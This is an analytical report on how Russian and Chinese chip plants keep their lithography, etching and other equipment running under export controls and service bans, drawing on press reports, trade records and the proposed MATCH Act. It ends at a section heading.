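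One Russian plant, Crocus NanoElectronics, did reach 65 nm, making memory chips. According to The Insider, it could carry out only half of the production steps and depended on foreign suppliers for the rest. Sanctions put it out of business, even though its own machines may have been in perfect working order.

### Parts for the PAS 5500

Many of the scanners in Russia are versions of the PAS 5500, the 1990s machine that ASML still supports. Some versions can print 90 nm chips. An embargoed owner could hardly choose a better scanner, because so many plants around the world still use it. When a plant closes or modernises, dealers strip its scanners and sell the parts online. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia is importing ASML equipment in parts to produce microchips* (2024) found such parts on eBay, often from sellers in Singapore and South Korea, which it lists as countries without sanctions on Russia.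 (South Korea does restrict many exports to Russia, so the sellers may have had more to fear than the article suggests.)

ASML's support for its lawful customers probably helps Russia too. It keeps old scanners in use, so parts stay in circulation and mechanics keep their skills.

Old nodes also tolerate larger alignment errors. If the layers of a chip must line up to within a quarter of its smallest feature, a 180 nm chip tolerates an error of 45 nm, but a 65 nm chip only 16 nm. A worn stage or a badly calibrated sensor that would ruin a 65 nm chip may therefore do no harm to a 180 nm one.

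The Dutch newspaper Trouw found in Russian customs records that small Russian importers obtained parts for these scanners at least 170 times between February 2022 and December 2023, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian firms bought Dutch microchip making machine parts via China* (2024). They bought the parts through Chinese middlemen. Sterling (2024) reported in *Russian firms bought spare parts for 25-year-old ASML machines, says newspaper Trouw* that the importers declined to comment and that Trouw could not trace the Chinese sellers.

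ASML told Reuters that it "doesn't interact with Russian distributors" and had sent nothing to Russia in recent years. It also said it had sold few machines there before the sanctions. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but its answer is consistent with the customs findings, which point to dealers in used parts.

Reuters could not verify Trouw's report, and Dutch ministers could not confirm the number of shipments. The ministers told members of parliament that strategic goods in general were still reaching Russia despite the sanctions (Tweede Kamer, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, 2024). They declined to say how many ASML machines were operating in Russia, because a company's past exports are confidential.

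According to The Insider, five industrial ASML machines were reportedly operating in Russia as of 2022, at Mikron, the Zelenograd Nanotechnology Center, the Scientific Research Institute for System Analysis and a company called Mapper. If each of the other three had at least one, Mikron had no more than two. It would then be like the clothing factory with two steam presses, unless it also had scanners from Nikon or Canon.

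The Insider's count of five scanners is probably too low. If 170 shipments in 23 months were spread over five machines, each would have received one about every three weeks, which is a lot even for an old scanner. The importers may have been building up stocks, or Russia may have had more scanners than The Insider knew about. The list leaves out Angstrem-T, a bankrupt plant that had bought ASML machines years earlier.

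The import values are hard to interpret as well:

| Goods | Period | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML-branded goods of all kinds | Since 2014 | $50 million | The Insider |
| ASML equipment declared by one importer, Krafttek | August to December 2023 | $1.8 million | Ukrainska Pravda |
| Photomasks for ASML machines | 2023 | Almost $3.5 million | The Insider |
| Goods for making chips and circuit boards | 2023 | $150.5 million | The Insider |

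Russia was buying parts of machines that were 15 to 20 years old, so The Insider's point that $50 million wouldn't buy one modern scanner, though true, isn't relevant. The largest figure in the table is too broad to measure chip plants' purchases well, since the buyers it covers include a maker of solar panels.

Of the imported items, the photomasks are the best evidence of chip production. A photomask is the master pattern for one layer of one chip, so a plant that orders new masks almost certainly means to print with them, whereas a spare lens or circuit board could sit in a warehouse for years. Van Gerven (2024) pointed out in *Evidence of rudimentary Russian chip manufacturing operations surfaces* that Trouw had little direct evidence of working production lines, and the mask imports partly make up for that.

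As in the aircraft trade, a new importer soon replaced a sanctioned one. AK Microtech imported ASML equipment until the company came under Western sanctions in July 2023, and Krafttek's declarations began the next month.

### Angstrem-T and the machines from AMD

In the late 2000s Russia tried to buy a whole chip plant second-hand. Angstrem-T, a company linked to Angstrem, bought production lines from the American chipmaker AMD's Dresden factory and planned to make 130 and 90 nm chips in Zelenograd.

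Kyiv Post quotes a report by local journalists who saw the plant in 2018. Its clean rooms contained 330 machines, all foreign, of which 150 (45 percent) were running. The plant seems to have needed the rest only for a higher output that it had not yet reached, so they had not necessarily broken down. Staff said that the makers' engineers used to maintain the equipment, and that after the American sanctions the plant had turned to the "Asian market" for maintenance.

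Angstrem-T went bankrupt in 2019 without establishing the production it had planned, although it had the machines, an agreement with IBM for the 90 nm process and some way of getting repairs. Sanctions made its work harder, but it was also a new plant with huge debts and few customers.

NM-Tekh is now rebuilding the site. The company says it has mastered 250 and 130 nm processes and is still developing 90 nm, according to CNews' *Таинственный российский производитель чипов выведет крупный завод на полную мощность в 2028 году* (2026). It plans to reach full capacity in 2028, which an earlier government plan put at 15,000 wafers a month. The state development corporation VEB.RF opened a credit line of 116.4 billion roubles for the project in 2023. NM-Tekh has to repay it by the end of 2027, before the plant is due to reach full capacity, so one of the two deadlines seems likely to change.

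Experts told CNews that besides installing the equipment, the plant has to produce chips of consistent quality and find people to service imported machines. Angstrem-T bought some of those machines second-hand more than fifteen years ago.

### One used etcher and the Belarusian link

NM-Tekh has also bought used equipment since the invasion. C4ADS (2025), an American research group that investigates illicit trade, traced one machine, a plasma etcher, with the Belarusian Investigative Center and other journalists. Plasma etchers use electrically charged gas to remove material from a wafer. The American company Applied Materials made this one, and the model appeared on its website between 2000 and 2002.

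Russian trade records show that on 1 December 2023 the Russian company Engineering Group imported a used Applied Materials etcher from Smart Kit, a Hong Kong firm. The machine had left from Taoyuan, Taiwan, and Izotec-M, a Belarusian company, received the payment. On 26 December, NM-Tekh imported an etcher from Izotec-M.

C4ADS thinks both records probably describe the same machine because they list the same net weight, 5,932 kilograms. The match is good evidence but not proof, because Engineering Group had imported other used American etchers under its former name, and two machines of the same model could weigh the same.

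Izotec-M is a joint venture between Izovac, a Minsk maker of vacuum equipment, and More Tech, a Taiwanese company that operates from Taoyuan. C4ADS suspects that one of Izovac's Taiwanese partners arranged the shipment, though it could not establish which. Its investigators had no access to Taiwan's export records. Two other companies affiliated with Izovac sent goods worth nearly $10 million to Russian defence firms between January 2022 and November 2024.

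This was a complicated route for a machine more than twenty years old, but a plant needs its etchers as much as its scanners. Used etchers may get far less attention than ASML parts simply because there is no European monopoly for journalists to ask about them.

Belarus also has its own chipmaker, Integral, in Minsk. Urusov lists it among the Soviet plants that ended up outside Russia when the Soviet Union broke up. C4ADS does not mention it in connection with the etcher, and there is much less public evidence about how Integral keeps its machines running than there is for the Zelenograd plants. The better-documented Belarusian contributions are Izovac's deliveries and the lithography machines of another Minsk firm, Planar.

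### Angstrem's lost profit

Angstrem itself is still in business, but its profit from sales fell by 98 percent in 2025, from 846.2 million roubles to 16.5 million, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Largest Chip Maker Posts 98% Profit Collapse*. (CNews calls Mikron the largest.) The embargo is probably not the whole explanation, because the accounts show at least three separate problems, two of which are old debts.

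The largest debt is the 236.3 billion roubles that Angstrem owes VEB.RF. It dates from 2008, when Angstrem guaranteed an 815 million euro loan for a new chip plant. The project failed, and the debt caused a record loss for Angstrem in 2024. In 2025, Angstrem also took on about 290 million roubles of liabilities because of a failed bank. These exceeded its net loss of 206.8 million roubles for the year, so it might have made a small profit without them.

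Neither debt explains the fall in profit from sales, because that figure excludes such liabilities. The Moscow Times says the 2024 loss was 47 times Angstrem's revenue, which implies revenue of about 5 billion roubles that year. Revenue fell to 4.1 billion in 2025, while costs fell only from about 4.2 billion to 4.1 billion. A chip plant has to pay for its clean rooms and engineers even when it has fewer orders, so a drop of less than a fifth in sales wiped out almost all of the profit.

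Broken machines may have reduced Angstrem's sales, but its customers, who include the Defence Ministry and state corporations, may also have ordered less. In a survey by the consultancy Strategy Partners, 55 percent of Russian microelectronics companies said demand had fallen in 2025, and 28 percent said it had risen. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Микроэлектроника в "замкнутом круге"* (2026) reports that the two most common explanations were lower state orders and a fall in investment caused by high interest rates. Weak demand therefore seems at least as likely a cause as missing parts.

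### Lithography machines from Minsk and Zelenograd

Russia and Belarus can make some lithography machines themselves. Planar's machines print features as small as 500 nm. The Insider dates this technology to 1995 and says it was obsolete by 1999.

The Zelenograd Nanotechnology Center completed a 350 nm lithography machine in March 2025, according to Notebookcheck. Dexter reported in *Россия запускает литографы в серию* (2026) that the first series-produced machine was due to reach its customer in December 2026.

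A 130 nm machine is further off. On 28 September 2026 the first deputy prime minister, Denis Manturov, said that Russia and Belarus had built a prototype with its own excimer laser, the type of light source that DUV scanners use (Life.ru's *Россия и Белоруссия создали первый литограф на 130 нанометров* (2026)). The same day the industry minister, Anton Alikhanov, said that development was still moving towards completion, according to РИА Новости's *Алиханов рассказал о разработке российского литографа на 130 нанометров* (2026). Both statements can be true, because a prototype that prints one good wafer still has to be developed into a production machine that prints thousands of matching ones.

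Even a successful 130 nm machine wouldn't let Russian plants do more than they already do with imported scanners, but it could replace those scanners when they wear out. The 350 nm machine could help sooner than its coarse resolution might lead readers to expect, because plants could use it to print a chip's coarser layers and save their best scanner for the finest ones.

Russia has also built a 150 nm machine that draws patterns with a beam of electrons, according to CNews' *В России создали суверенную установку электронно-лучевой литографии* (2026). This method is far too slow for mass production, but it can make photomasks, which Russia has been importing. A plant needs a new set of masks for every chip design, so Russian-made masks might reduce the plant's dependence on foreign suppliers more quickly than a Russian-made scanner would.

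### How much the plants produce

The evidence so far suggests that Russian plants are running but gives little indication of how well. Figures on Mikron's yield, breakdowns and share of capacity in use between 2024 and 2026 are not readily available.

The closest available figure is a nationwide estimate from Konstantin Lapotko, a project manager at SNDGLOBAL, who gives no published method. He thinks Russian plants actually process about 8,000 wafers a month, counted as 200 mm wafers, while Russian demand for chips at 90 nm and above would require about 30,000 (Dexter's *В России запустят крупную фабрику мощностью 15 тыс. пластин в месяц* (2026)).

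Imports of blank wafers provide a rough check on Lapotko's figure of 8,000 a month. Epiel, a Zelenograd company that prepares wafers for other Russian chipmakers, imported $2.2 million worth in 2023, according to The Insider. In a tender that year, NM-Tekh offered 18.5 million roubles for 2,500 wafers, or roughly $100 each. At that price, Epiel's imports come to about 1,800 wafers a month, less than a quarter of Lapotko's figure. Epiel was only one of the largest importers and also handles smaller, cheaper wafers, so this estimate is compatible with Lapotko's figure, but it gives no reason to think 8,000 is too low.

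These purchases also kept some consumables coming, so the plants avoided the quick failure that a complete loss should cause. Miller concluded in *The Impact of Semiconductor Sanctions on Russia* that Russian chipmakers were still operating with imported Western materials. He found little evidence that they had raised their output, and thought export controls were probably why.

The industry's own complaints suggest a different reason. More than 80 percent of the companies in the Strategy Partners survey said their main problem was unpredictable and insufficient demand, which seems odd if demand is almost four times what the plants process. Yuri Tyurin, the technical director of a Russian software firm, offered Rossiyskaya Gazeta an explanation. Engineers design a device around a particular chip, so switching to a Russian one means redesigning the circuit board, rewriting software and repeating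 tests. The Russian chip also usually costs more in small batches. Customers wait for a lower price, but the plant can't lower it without bigger orders. Miller's explanation and Tyurin's may both be right, and the wafer count is consistent with either.

The Insider also says that Mikron makes up to 4 billion chips a year. That is about 27 for every person in Russia, far more than the country could use in bank cards and passports. If Mikron processed all of Lapotko's 8,000 wafers a month, each wafer would have to hold more than 40,000 chips, each smaller than a square millimetre. The 4 billion figure is plausible only if most of the chips are very small and simple, like those in disposable transport tickets.

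Small chips are also a poor test of a plant's condition. In the simplest model, defects fall on a wafer at random and any one of them ruins the chip it hits. The yield is then

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the chip in square centimetres. Suppose worn machines and impure chemicals raise D from 0.5 to 2.

| Chip | Area | Yield with 0.5 defects per cm² | Yield with 2 defects per cm² |
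|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket chip | 0.5 mm² | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| Small controller | 5 mm² | 98% | 90% |
| Large processor | 100 mm² | 61% | 14% |

If the number of defects quadruples, the plant loses less than 1 percent of its ticket chips but more than three-quarters of its good processors. Its machines could therefore deteriorate a great deal without noticeably reducing the supply of chips for metro tickets.

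## Chinese fabs after American and Dutch limits on service

Chinese fabs have lost only part of their foreign support. American toolmakers can no longer service machines in the country's most advanced plants, but ASML and Tokyo Electron, a large Japanese toolmaker, still can. No advanced fab already in production has lost all its suppliers at once, but the Chinese plants provide the closest evidence of how newer tools would fare under a full embargo, because their machines are much closer to the state of the art than Mikron's old scanners.

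### Fujian Jinhua: a new plant without suppliers

Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed company, lost more than any other Chinese chipmaker. It was spending more than $5 billion on a plant to make DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. On 29 October 2018 the US Commerce Department announced that it was adding Jinhua to its Entity List, which bars American firms from supplying a listed company without a licence. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, the largest American toolmakers, withdrew their engineers within days. UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker developing Jinhua's production process, also stopped work. In January 2019 the Financial Times reported that the plant would halt in March because it was running out of materials.

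A plant that is still installing its tools depends on their makers far more than one already in production. The makers' engineers assemble each machine, align it and process test wafers until the results meet the specification. They then help the plant find settings such as temperatures, gas flows and exposure times. The result of each step depends on the steps before it, so tuning the sequence takes months. If the engineers leave when 95 percent of the machines are ready, the plant may still produce nothing. A plant in production already has its settings, some spare parts and technicians who have watched the makers' engineers at work.

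Jinhua lost its process partner and its supplies in the same few months as it lost service, so its case can't isolate the effect of losing service. It also faced American criminal charges of stealing trade secrets from Micron, a rival memory maker. UMC pleaded guilty in a related case in 2020, but a US judge acquitted Jinhua in February 2024.

The plant eventually made memory. By late 2024, the Korean press was reporting that Jinhua was one of two Chinese companies selling DDR4, an older kind of DRAM, at about half the usual price. The other was CXMT, which was also new in 2018 but kept its foreign suppliers. CXMT began mass production in 2019 and became China's main DRAM maker. The embargo seems to have delayed Jinhua by about five years and taken away its chance of leading the industry.

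### YMTC: a working plant that wanted to grow

YMTC, in Wuhan, makes flash memory, which stores data in phones and solid-state drives. Its plant was already running in October 2022, when the United States barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence. For flash memory, the rules applied to chips with 128 or more layers of memory cells, which YMTC already made. American toolmakers withdrew their staff from the plant within about a week. In December, the US government also added YMTC to its Entity List.

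YMTC's existing lines kept running, but the company delayed its expansion and reportedly cut about a tenth of its jobs. The research firm TrendForce predicted that December that YMTC might have to leave the market for this type of flash memory by 2024. In early 2025, the chip analysis firm TechInsights found a YMTC chip in a retail drive with about 270 working layers, close to the best from Korean and American makers.

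YMTC publishes little about its output, so the short-term damage is hard to measure. Press estimates in 2025 put its capacity at about 130,000 wafers a month, less than half of the 300,000 it had planned when it began building in 2016. Weak memory prices in 2023 probably caused some of that gap.

YMTC replaced some of its American machines with Chinese ones. According to reports in mid-2025, Chinese machines made up about 45 percent of its equipment, and the company was preparing a trial line that used only Chinese tools. At the end of that year, Reuters reported that Beijing was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. This added official pressure to YMTC's commercial reason for relying less on foreign tools.

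Flash memory is the easiest kind of advanced chip to make with Chinese tools. Its makers fit more data on a chip mainly by stacking more layers, which depends on deposition machines and etchers that can cut deep, narrow holes. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* rates China's best machines of both kinds at or near the level advanced chips require. China is furthest behind in lithography, but YMTC could still buy many foreign scanners.

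### SMIC: advanced chips from immersion scanners

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has kept the most foreign service of the three, and it makes the chips that worry Washington most. The Netherlands blocked the first sale of an EUV scanner to China in 2019. SMIC therefore uses immersion scanners, the most capable type of DUV machine, which have a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. The finest pattern a scanner can print in one exposure is roughly

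half-pitch = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

The half-pitch is the width of one line in a pattern of equal lines and gaps. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k depends on the process. An immersion scanner uses light with a wavelength of 193 nm and has a numerical aperture of 1.35. With a k of 0.28, which is demanding but practical, the narrowest lines it can print are 40 nm wide. The finest lines in a 7 nm chip are about 20 nm wide, despite the node's name.

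Engineers get around this limit by making one layer in several stages. For example, they can print half of the lines, then the other half in the gaps. SMIC was making 7 nm chips this way by 2022. In December 2025 TechInsights found that a Huawei phone chip had been made with a newer SMIC process, more advanced than the 7 nm one but still behind the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

This method makes a fab more sensitive to losing service. A layer that needs three exposures takes three times as much scanner time, so the plant loses more wafer output when a scanner breaks. The exposures must also line up to within about 5 nm, if the tolerance is again a quarter of the smallest feature. The extra steps also reduce yield. If a hundred extra steps each ruined one chip in a thousand, about 10 percent of the chips would be lost. IO+ notes that the process costs more and yields less, but that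 Huawei still gets its Ascend AI chips this way.

SMIC cannot get American service for its advanced lines. When the 2022 rules came out, ASML told its American employees to stop supporting Chinese customers, but ASML's other employees could continue. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, confirmed in July 2024 that the company still had staff in Chinese customers' fabs, according to TrendForce's *ASML Might Not Be Able to Provide Advanced Chipmaking Maintenance Services* (2024). ChinaTalk describes full-time teams from ASML and Tokyo Electron who calibrate tools, replace parts and do preventive maintenance. SMIC's progress is therefore evidence that an advanced fab can keep running without American engineers, but it doesn't show what would happen to the scanners without ASML.

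### The rules in late 2026

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands, the three main supplier countries, have separate rules, and the American ones are the strictest. Japan has required export licences for 23 categories of chipmaking equipment since July 2023, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026). The Netherlands bars exports of EUV scanners to China and requires licences for the more advanced immersion scanners.

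| Supplier | Service to advanced Chinese fabs now | Under the MATCH Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| American toolmakers | Barred | Barred by statute, so a president could not lift the ban alone |
| ASML | Allowed, with Dutch licences for some equipment and parts | Licence required for all servicing, and officials must refuse it |
| Tokyo Electron | Allowed under Japanese rules | Same as for ASML |

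Even the American withdrawal happened in stages. TrendForce's *ASML Moves Ahead with New Beijing Repair Hub in 2025* (2025) reported that Applied Materials had to stop maintenance for some Chinese customers, which cost it $400 million in revenue in its 2025 financial year. Some of those customers must have been receiving American service until shortly before then. The loss was under 2 percent of the company's annual revenue, but losing the maintenance may have mattered much more to the plants.

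Meanwhile ASML was planning a centre in Beijing for repairing and reusing parts. According to the Chinese outlet icsmart, it would save transport time and make spare parts cheaper. Only months earlier, in August 2024, Bloomberg had reported that the Dutch government was unlikely to renew some maintenance and parts licences that expired at the end of the year, and that some machines might stop working properly as early as 2025. ASML was still servicing advanced Chinese fabs in 2026, so the government must have either renewed most of the licences or let them lapse for only a few machines or customers.

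The MATCH Act would remove that discretion. The version introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in April 2026 (*MATCH Act*, 2026) defines servicing to include remote diagnosis, troubleshooting and sharing good maintenance practice. It would give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching rules, with one possible extension of 90 days. If they didn't, the United States would extend its own controls to foreign machines with any controlled American content.

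The bill covers every plant that SMIC, YMTC, CXMT, Huawei or the chipmaker Hua Hong has ever owned or controlled. TrendForce says that when the rules applied to particular sites, Chinese firms could buy a scanner for an old-generation plant and then move it to an advanced one. The bill would prevent this. It exempts existing plants in China that foreign companies own and run. The law would expire after five years.

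The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. A House committee had approved it in April, and by July senators planned to attach it to the defence bill that Congress passes every year (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding the chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Congressional leaders wanted a final vote before the year-end recess (葉, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, 2026).

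The proposed service ban may have been weakened in Congress. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools, rather than being banned outright from servicing them. The original text also used licences but required officials to refuse them. The change therefore matters only if the final law drops that requirement, and its effect would then depend on how many licences each administration grants.

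The Dutch government still opposes the bill. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise" before a summit on 2 December, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). ASML also faces pressure from Beijing, which adopted decrees in 2026 that threaten foreign firms with heavy penalties if they break contracts to obey foreign sanctions. A service ban could therefore leave ASML in violation of either the ban or Chinese law.

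### Replacing ASML's engineers and parts

Chinese fabs could probably replace most of the service engineers. ASML and Tokyo Electron recruit many of their service staff in China, and ChinaTalk expects them to join the fabs at higher salaries if their employers leave. Subcontractors already do some of the work. But specialists from the Netherlands handle some jobs, and a fab may need them only when something serious has gone wrong. Former employees would also lose access to ASML's updates and to colleagues who have seen the same fault elsewhere.

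Parts are a harder problem. A DUV scanner's laser wears out, and the usual suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Gigaphoton of Japan. ChinaTalk considers the bill too vague to tell whether these suppliers could keep delivering, and expects light enforcement. The bill as introduced looks stricter than ChinaTalk suggests, since it would bar nearly any item with American content from going to a covered plant. A Chinese company, RSLaser, might supply replacements. Unauthorised parts makers are common in the industry, and some work from leaked designs.

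Fabs can stockpile parts while the bill is debated, and the 150-day deadline alone would give them time to build a reserve. A plant that bought parts at three times its normal rate for those 150 days would end up with about 300 days' extra supply. The bill would require officials who want the 90-day extension to report what they have done to prevent stockpiling. Lasers and electronics are easier to stockpile than chemicals that expire, and a reserve doesn't help if the part that fails is one the plant didn't stock.

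ASML's service revenue gives a rough idea of how much work the fabs would have to replace. IO+ puts that revenue at $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year in China and says that more than 300 DUV machines of the kind at issue are thought to be running there. That would be $3 million to $5 million per machine, but the true figure is lower because ASML also services older equipment in China.

### Copying the scanners

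China is also building its own immersion scanners. Shanghai Aishengna, a state-backed company that took over teams from earlier Chinese lithography firms, aims to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026). The first were due to go to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. China imported 95 DUV systems in 2025, about five times Aishengna's 2027 target. The import figure may include simpler DUV machines, in which case the gap in immersion scanners is smaller.

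The most ambitious project is an EUV scanner. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype early that year, which filled most of a factory floor. Former ASML engineers helped build it using parts from older ASML machines. Young graduates took components apart to learn how to reproduce them.

The prototype could produce EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. Producing the light is hard, and ASML's machines do it by hitting tiny drops of molten tin with a laser tens of thousands of times a second. A scanner must then reflect the light off a mask and focus it on a moving wafer. Because air and glass absorb EUV light, this has to be done in a vacuum with extremely smooth mirrors. Reuters' sources said the team was struggling with the optics, which ASML buys from the German company Zeiss.

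The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML had a prototype in 2001, and chips made with EUV went on sale in 2019. The Shenzhen team should need less time because it knows that the design works and has people who helped build it. Their involvement makes the project weak evidence for reverse engineering alone, since a team with only the machine would have had a much harder task.

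### The argument over a full service ban

FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group that endorsed the bill, argues that a ban could make Huawei's machines obsolete within a few years. ChinaTalk cites experts who think the advanced tools would all be inoperable within a year, though it doubts that Chinese fabs would stop suddenly. TrendForce, whose forecast is the mildest, expects slower expansion, higher costs and larger stocks of parts in the short term.

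These forecasts imply very different rates of loss, which can be compared using the formula for a shrinking fleet, with Chinese-made scanners as the outside supply. Suppose China starts with 300 scanners and makes 20 more each year, the target for 2027.

| Share of scanners lost for good each year | Working after 1 year | Working after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 305 | 322 |
| 10% | 290 | 261 |
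| 20% | 264 | 174 |
| 50% | 198 | 61 |

The number of working scanners falls only if more than about one in 15 fails permanently each year. The claim "obsolete within a few years" would hold only at a failure rate near the bottom of the table. The law would expire after five years.

The table probably understates the damage to advanced chips. A scanner that has drifted by 10 nm can't print the finest layers of a 7 nm chip, but it can still print coarser ones. SMIC could therefore have most of its scanners running while its output of AI chips fell sharply. SMIC would presumably save its best machines for the finest layers, which would slow the decline.

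Opponents say that a ban would push China to build its own tools sooner. ASML has made this argument repeatedly, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). It has a large financial interest, since JPMorgan estimates that the controls could cut its 2028 revenue by 10 percent. Critics cited by IO+ add that fabs with no ASML service left to lose would be freer to take apart, modify and copy their scanners.

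John Moolenaar, a Republican sponsor of the bill, replies that China will use the machines to build its own industry and drive ASML out of the market anyway. The Shenzhen project supports this view, because it was under way years before anyone proposed the MATCH Act. YMTC's experience partly supports the opponents. Chinese fabs had little reason to risk production on unproven local etchers while they could get American ones with full service. When the fabs lost that service, Chinese toolmakers gained customers who had to put up with early faults and help fix them.

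How much a service ban would increase China's independence depends on the type of machine. In etching and deposition, American controls have already pushed Chinese fabs towards local suppliers, and a ban on Tokyo Electron's service would push them further. In lithography, the main obstacle may be optics that take many years to master, rather than a lack of money or orders. If so, a ban would speed up the arrival of Chinese scanners by less time than it would take off the life of the ASML ones. On that reasoning, SMIC has much more to lose than YMTC.

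The bill's slow progress has helped the fabs. They have known since April 2026 that they might lose service, so they have had time and good reason to buy parts, train staff and test Chinese machines while ASML's engineers were still there to help.

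## How far the lessons reach to advanced chipmaking tools

Nobody has yet run a large group of advanced scanners for years without the maker's support, so a forecast has to start with how the machines' parts fail. Some parts wear out on a known schedule, and others last as long as the scanner. A few can spoil chips while still appearing to work.

### What wears out in a scanner

An immersion scanner gets its light from an argon fluoride laser. Electrical discharges in a chamber of gas produce each pulse and slowly erode the electrodes, while the light damages the nearby optics. Cymer (2017), ASML's laser subsidiary, said its earlier lasers needed servicing every 30 billion pulses, which a busy fab reached in seven or eight months. A new chamber raised the limit to 40 billion, or about ten months. *Argon Fluoride Light Source* (2020) describes a later model that could run for a year between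 scheduled services. Engineers replace several worn parts in each planned service, so an owner who had stored the right parts might manage one or two services alone.

An EUV light source is much more complicated. *Light sources for EUV lithography* (Fomenkov and colleagues, 2017) describes a powerful carbon dioxide laser, a system that steers and focuses its beam, and a vacuum vessel that holds a droplet generator, a curved collector mirror and sensors. The laser hits each droplet of tin twice, first to flatten it and then to turn it into glowing plasma (Bits&Chips, *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*). Some tin flies towards the mirror. A flow of gas turns it into compounds that the gas can carry away, but the mirror still gets dirty over time.

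Collector mirrors last far longer than they used to. Chen reports in *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE* that in 2021 they lost 10 percent of their reflectivity after 200 billion pulses, or about 46 days of continuous running. At that rate, a mirror would have lost more than half its reflectivity in a year. Bits&Chips reports that current sources typically run for well over a year before engineers swap the mirror. The swap took less than eight hours on a model that ASML presented in 2019.

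Getting a fresh mirror is harder, because somebody has to recoat the old one or make a new one. Semiconductor Digest notes that synchrotron laboratories use similar multilayer coatings, so Chinese physicists probably have some of the necessary skills. An owner can also leave a dim mirror in place. The scanner then takes longer to deliver the light each exposure needs, but it can still print a good pattern.

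The lenses or mirrors that project the pattern normally stay in a scanner for its whole life. A fab that damaged a set from Zeiss would have almost no other source for a replacement. Nikon also builds immersion scanners, but its lenses don't fit ASML's machines.

The wafer stage carries the wafer under these optics. On ASML's modern machines it floats magnetically, so it has no bearings to wear out. But the hoses and cables attached to it bend with every movement, and the wafer rests on many tiny pins that wear down and collect dirt. If a speck lifts the wafer at one point, the pattern there goes out of focus. The sensors that track the stage also drift, so engineers have to keep checking them.

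An EUV scanner's vacuum pumps are among the easier parts to replace because many industries use them, but a leak can contaminate the mirrors.

A scanner's calibration depends on other machines. ASML sells measuring systems that check how well the layers on finished wafers line up, and its software then adjusts the scanner from one wafer to the next. If the measuring system fails, the scanner can keep running on old corrections while its errors grow.

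| Part | Immersion DUV | EUV | Who else could repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source | Laser chamber and optics, every 10 to 12 months | Collector mirror, after more than a year | DUV: Gigaphoton, if Japan allowed it, or perhaps RSLaser. EUV: perhaps the Shenzhen team, in time |
| Projection optics | Usually last as long as the machine | Usually last as long as the machine | Almost nobody |
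| Wafer stage | Hoses, cables and wafer supports, as they wear | The same, in a vacuum | Good workshops, for the simpler parts |
| Sensors | Regular checks for drift | The same, with tighter limits | Fab engineers can check them, but few firms could make them |
| Vacuum | Not needed | Pumps and seals | Vacuum equipment firms |
| Software and calibration | Continual corrections | Continual corrections | Fab engineers, as long as ASML's software works |

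Unplanned breakdowns matter too. Immersion scanners can often run for months without maintenance and for much longer before they need a spare part, according to ChinaTalk's *Lithography*. EUV scanners have been less dependable. In mid-2021, even with ASML's full support, their availability ranged from 75 to 95 percent. Chen's figures for that quarter imply about 1,250 wafers per machine per day, half the best daily total of 2,500. Some of the shortfall may reflect a lack of orders, but this output is still the right baseline for judging an embargoed fab.

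Slower repairs alone would lower availability a good deal:

availability = time between breakdowns ÷ (time between breakdowns + repair time)

Suppose a scanner runs for ten days between breakdowns and ASML's engineers take one day to repair it. It is then available 91 percent of the time. If local engineers take five days, that falls to 67 percent, even though the scanner breaks down no more often.

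### How many scanners exist

EUV scanners are scarce, and TSMC owns more than half of them. Industry sources estimated that it had over 100 in 2023 (DIGITIMES, 2024). AnandTech's *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success* (2024) reported that TSMC put its share at 56 percent of the world's total, so there were about 180 in all. ASML shipped 44 more in 2024 and 48 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030*. TrendForce reported that ASML expected to ship about 65 of the standard type in 2026. That would bring the total to roughly 340 by the end of 2026, if none are retired.

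Immersion scanners are much more common. ASML shipped 129 in 2024 and 131 in 2025, and fabs have used them for about two decades, so there are probably well over a thousand worldwide. Chiu (2026) says in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* that China relies on 343 DUV machines for advanced chips. Powers (2023) reports in *Revitalization through refurbishment* that more than 5,000 ASML machines of all types were in use at the end of 2022.

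### Etchers, deposition tools and inspection

Etchers and deposition tools use up parts faster than scanners do, but a fab can replace those parts more easily. The plasma that etches a wafer also wears away the rings and liners around it, so fabs change them routinely. Many are simple shapes in quartz, ceramic or silicon, and independent firms already make them. A large fab has many similar chambers, so it can strip one for parts without losing much output.

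Small errors in a replacement part can disrupt the chipmaking process. In a plasma etcher, for example, a ring of slightly the wrong size can change how fast the plasma etches the edge of every wafer, and engineers then have to find new settings. TrendForce expects independent firms to struggle to replace the original toolmakers fully, because the tools combine precision components with proprietary software and process settings.

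Inspection tools are different because a fab can process wafers without them, although defects come to light later. ASML says one of its newer inspection machines can reveal defects up to a month and a half earlier than electrical tests at the end of the line. A fab that starts 30,000 wafers a month would process another 45,000 in that time, possibly all with the same fault.

### How a small drift makes scrap

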